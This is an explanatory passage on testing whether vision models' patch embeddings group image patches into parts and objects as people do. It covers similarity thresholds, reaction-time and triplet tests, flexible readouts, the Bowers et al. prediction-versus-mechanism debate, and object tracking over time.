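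The individual numbers in the embeddings can also change without affecting the model's answers because, as with the Gram matrix, rotating all the embeddings together changes none of the dot products. For example, rotating the first two numbers of model B by 45 degrees changes the left body's (0.8, 0) to about (0.57, 0.57) and the right body's (0, 0.8) to about (−0.57, 0.57). Before the rotation, each of these two numbers is nonzero for only one mug, but afterwards both are nonzero for both mugs. Agreement with people about which patches belong together is therefore no evidence that a model has a particular unit for each object.

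Even without a rotation, small changes to any of the numbers would leave both models on the right side of the threshold. In model B, the similarity between a mug's body and its handle could fall from 0.64 to 0.51 without changing the answers.

### What reaction times, triplets and parts add

Reaction times can distinguish models A and B. Suppose we add a second patch on the left mug's body, with the same embedding as the first. In the two-dot study by Adeli and colleagues, people took longer when a boundary inside the object ran between the dots, so we expect them to link the two body patches faster than the body and the handle. In model B, the similarity is 1 between the two body patches and 0.64 between the body and the handle, which is the right order if more similar patches are easier to link. In model A, both similarities are 1, so it predicts no difference.

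That "if" is an extra assumption. For pairs on different objects, it seems more natural to assume the reverse, that people are quickest when two patches are least alike. Reaction times also depend on things unrelated to grouping, such as how visible a dot is. Even perfect reaction times would only give the order of the similarities. Cubing every similarity in model B would change the values 1, 0.64, 0.36 and 0 to 1, 0.26, 0.05 and 0, but their order would stay the same, and a lower threshold would still separate the two mugs.

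Odd-one-out judgements give inequalities. If a person sees patches *a*, *b* and *c* and picks *c*, then the model should satisfy

*s*(*a*, *b*) > *s*(*a*, *c*) and *s*(*a*, *b*) > *s*(*b*, *c*).

These inequalities can reveal structure inside an object, for example when someone sees two body patches and a handle patch and picks the handle as the odd one out. They can also show which of several different objects a person finds most alike. But they don't determine the threshold for counting two things as one object. Most people would presumably pick the saucer if they saw two mugs and a saucer, but this doesn't mean they regard the mugs as one object, because the task doesn't test that.

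Judgements about parts and wholes require more than a single partition. A person might say that a patch at the base of the handle goes with the tip of the handle, and also with the body beside it, but that the tip and the body are different things. Each answer is reasonable, but together they break transitivity, so no partition can fit them all. Wiggins gives a similar example for counting. The Pope's crown is made of crowns, so there is no definite number of crowns on his head.

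One solution is to ask about each level separately, with the questions "Are these on the same part?" and "Are these on the same object?" Each question can have transitive answers, and the resulting groupings are nested, with every part inside one object. Model B can represent both groupings with the same similarities. A threshold of 0.9 groups the two body patches without the handle, and a threshold of 0.5 groups all three as one mug. Model A can represent only the second grouping.

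For every threshold to produce a partition, the similarities among any three patches must satisfy

*s*(*i*, *k*) ≥ min(*s*(*i*, *j*), *s*(*j*, *k*)).

Model B doesn't meet this condition. At a threshold of 0.3, it groups the left handle with the left body (0.64) and the left body with the right body (0.36), but not the left handle with the right body (0). The model divides the scene usably into parts and objects, but lowering the threshold doesn't produce a sensible group of all mugs. People's answers about categories would test that third level.

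### How a flexible readout weakens the constraints

So far, the similarity measure has been fixed in advance. Many of the studies instead trained a readout, which changes what the judgements can rule out. Model C is model B with 0.8 and 0.6 swapped, so the left body is (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0). The body and handle of one mug now have a similarity of 0.36, while the two bodies have a similarity of 0.64. No threshold gives the person's answers, because model C groups patches by part instead of by mug. But a readout that doubles the first two numbers raises the similarity of body and handle to 1.44 and leaves that of the bodies at 0.64, so a threshold between these values gives the person's answers.

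Model C contains information about which mug is which, but this does not show that it organises the scene as the person does. The readout's score measures how well that information can be recovered, while the original similarities measure how the model organises the scene.

With a more flexible readout, passing may show very little. A single image might have 196 patches, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. If none of these embeddings is a weighted sum of the others, a linear readout can map them onto any 196 vectors, so it can reproduce any partition of that image, including a random one. A matrix that weighs every pair of dimensions, like the one in the quadratic probe, has 295,296 adjustable numbers even if it must be symmetric.

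The same problem affects the other kinds of judgement. A readout trained on reaction times can learn an ordering that isn't in the raw similarities, and a learned matrix can reverse a model's odd-one-out choices. Separate readouts for parts and wholes could both succeed on the same embeddings.

Testing the readout on new images restores much of the constraint, because the same weights must then work for scenes they weren't fitted to. The better studies of probes and reaction times use held-out data for this reason. It also helps to report how well the model does without any training, and how well the same readout learns an arbitrary grouping. If the readout learned arbitrary groupings just as easily, and they also carried over to new images, its success with real objects wouldn't be specific to them.

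### Prediction and shared mechanism

A model that passes every one of these tests with a simple, fixed readout could still arrive at its answers differently from people. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, make this objection to the claim that deep networks are the best models of human object recognition. They borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock despite having an entirely different mechanism.

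Bowers and colleagues distinguish prediction-based experiments from controlled ones. In a prediction-based experiment, researchers measure how well a model predicts responses to a varied set of images. The images usually offer several cues at once. Faces, for instance, share a shape and tend to share colour and texture, so a model that relies on texture might predict the responses of people who rely on shape. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one property of the images, for example by replacing photographs with line drawings, and check whether the change affects people and the model in the same way.

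The objection also applies to benchmarks built from controlled experiments. Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates models on how well they predict brain activity and behaviour, includes human data from 17 kinds of image manipulation. But it averages a model's performance over all of them, which Bowers and colleagues say hides the effect of each manipulation. They want severe tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong in a relevant way. They also want each model to explain many different findings, since there are fewer ways to explain a varied set of results than a single one.

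In the collision experiments, Gizdov and colleagues found that thickening the true outlines of polygons and then shrinking them back matched the average human error about as well as the best segmentation networks did. An operation with one adjustable setting and a network with millions of learned parameters can hardly share a mechanism, so at least one of them must work differently from people despite matching their average error.

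The Gram-matrix experiment by Adeli and colleagues is stronger in one respect, because it changed the patch similarities inside a model while keeping most of the model the same. Bowers and colleagues would still object that the reaction times came from ordinary photographs. The result shows that the copied similarities help predict people's responses, but not which cues in the photographs people and the model both use. The tests with fragmented outlines and rearranged image pieces are better for identifying shared cues, because each isolates a particular cue.

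The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published replies alongside the article. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo and colleagues complained that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without offering an alternative, and defended shared public benchmarks that anyone can add tests to. Golan and colleagues, including Peters and Kriegeskorte, argued that neural networks are a language for stating many hypotheses, so the failure of particular networks is a normal part of research and doesn't refute the approach. They also pointed out that networks, unlike most psychological theories, make predictions for any image. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos took a middle position in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, writing that a good model should both predict and explain.

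These replies are mostly about how to make progress, and they don't refute the logical point that good prediction doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Good prediction still matters, because a model that can't predict people's responses is a poor candidate for explaining them. The claim by Bowers and colleagues that deep networks account for almost no findings from psychology has held up less well. In the later study by Lonnqvist and colleagues, for example, models with more training data showed more of the human advantage for outline fragments that point along the contour.

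### What still images leave out

Peters and Kriegeskorte argued in 2021 that a model of human object perception must reproduce how people see objects over time. Most comparisons of vision models with people use still images, which cover only some of this behaviour.

Completion behind occluders is the easiest part to study with still images. Peters and Kriegeskorte report that completion takes time to develop, which suggests that signals pass back and forth in the visual system. Completion can also override what people know. If a box hides the middle of a row of horses, people may see one impossibly long horse behind it.

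Naming the object in a partly covered photograph doesn't require completing its shape, so a better test could use another finding that Peters and Kriegeskorte mention. People complete a shape when something covers part of it, but not when that part is missing. Researchers could compare a model's embeddings of a full circle, a circle partly behind a square and a circle with the same piece cut out. If the model completes shapes, the covered circle should be closer to the full one than the cut circle is. Researchers would have to vary the square to check that its presence alone didn't cause the difference.

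Judgements about still images don't test tracking. Even in the collision task, where people had to follow a polygon after it faded from view, the researchers gave the models the polygon's true velocity, so the models didn't have to estimate it. SAM 3 can follow objects through a video, but high accuracy wouldn't make its tracking human-like. A model that followed 50 identical discs without error, for example, would be doing something no person can. Peters and Kriegeskorte recommend measuring how performance changes with conditions such as the number of objects.

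The persistence of objects that are out of sight is also missing. Adults can track objects that disappear completely behind something else, with no noticeable loss of performance. When moving objects suddenly vanish, people can report the objects' positions and motion but have trouble recalling their colours and shapes. People also seem to predict a hidden object's path from its speed and direction, but not its acceleration.

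In the *tunnel effect*, an object goes behind a screen and comes out with a different colour, or as a different kind of thing, and people may still see a single object if the timing and path fit. They are more likely to do so when the two appearances are similar. This is further evidence that people can track an object without a fixed category. Newstead illustrates the drawback of relying only on motion with a grey cat that walks under a car and a black cat that walks out where the first would have emerged. An observer who used only motion would count one cat instead of two.

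Neither answer in the tunnel effect is objectively correct, so a benchmark with annotated masks can't score a model's answer. That answer has to be compared with what people report.

Even a very flexible readout of separate frames can't replace a test of tracking. Suppose two identical mugs slide around a table in full view. In one video they swap places, and in another each returns to where it started. The first frames of the two videos are identical, and so are the last frames. A person who watched both would say that only in the second video is the mug on the left at the end the same one that was there at the start. A model that processes each frame separately produces the same pair of first-frame and last-frame embeddings for both videos. Any readout that compares only those frames must therefore give the same answer for both videos and be wrong about one of them.

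To get both right, the model has to use the frames in between. If the mugs also pass behind a cereal box, some of those frames show neither mug, and the model has to store each mug's previous position and direction of motion.
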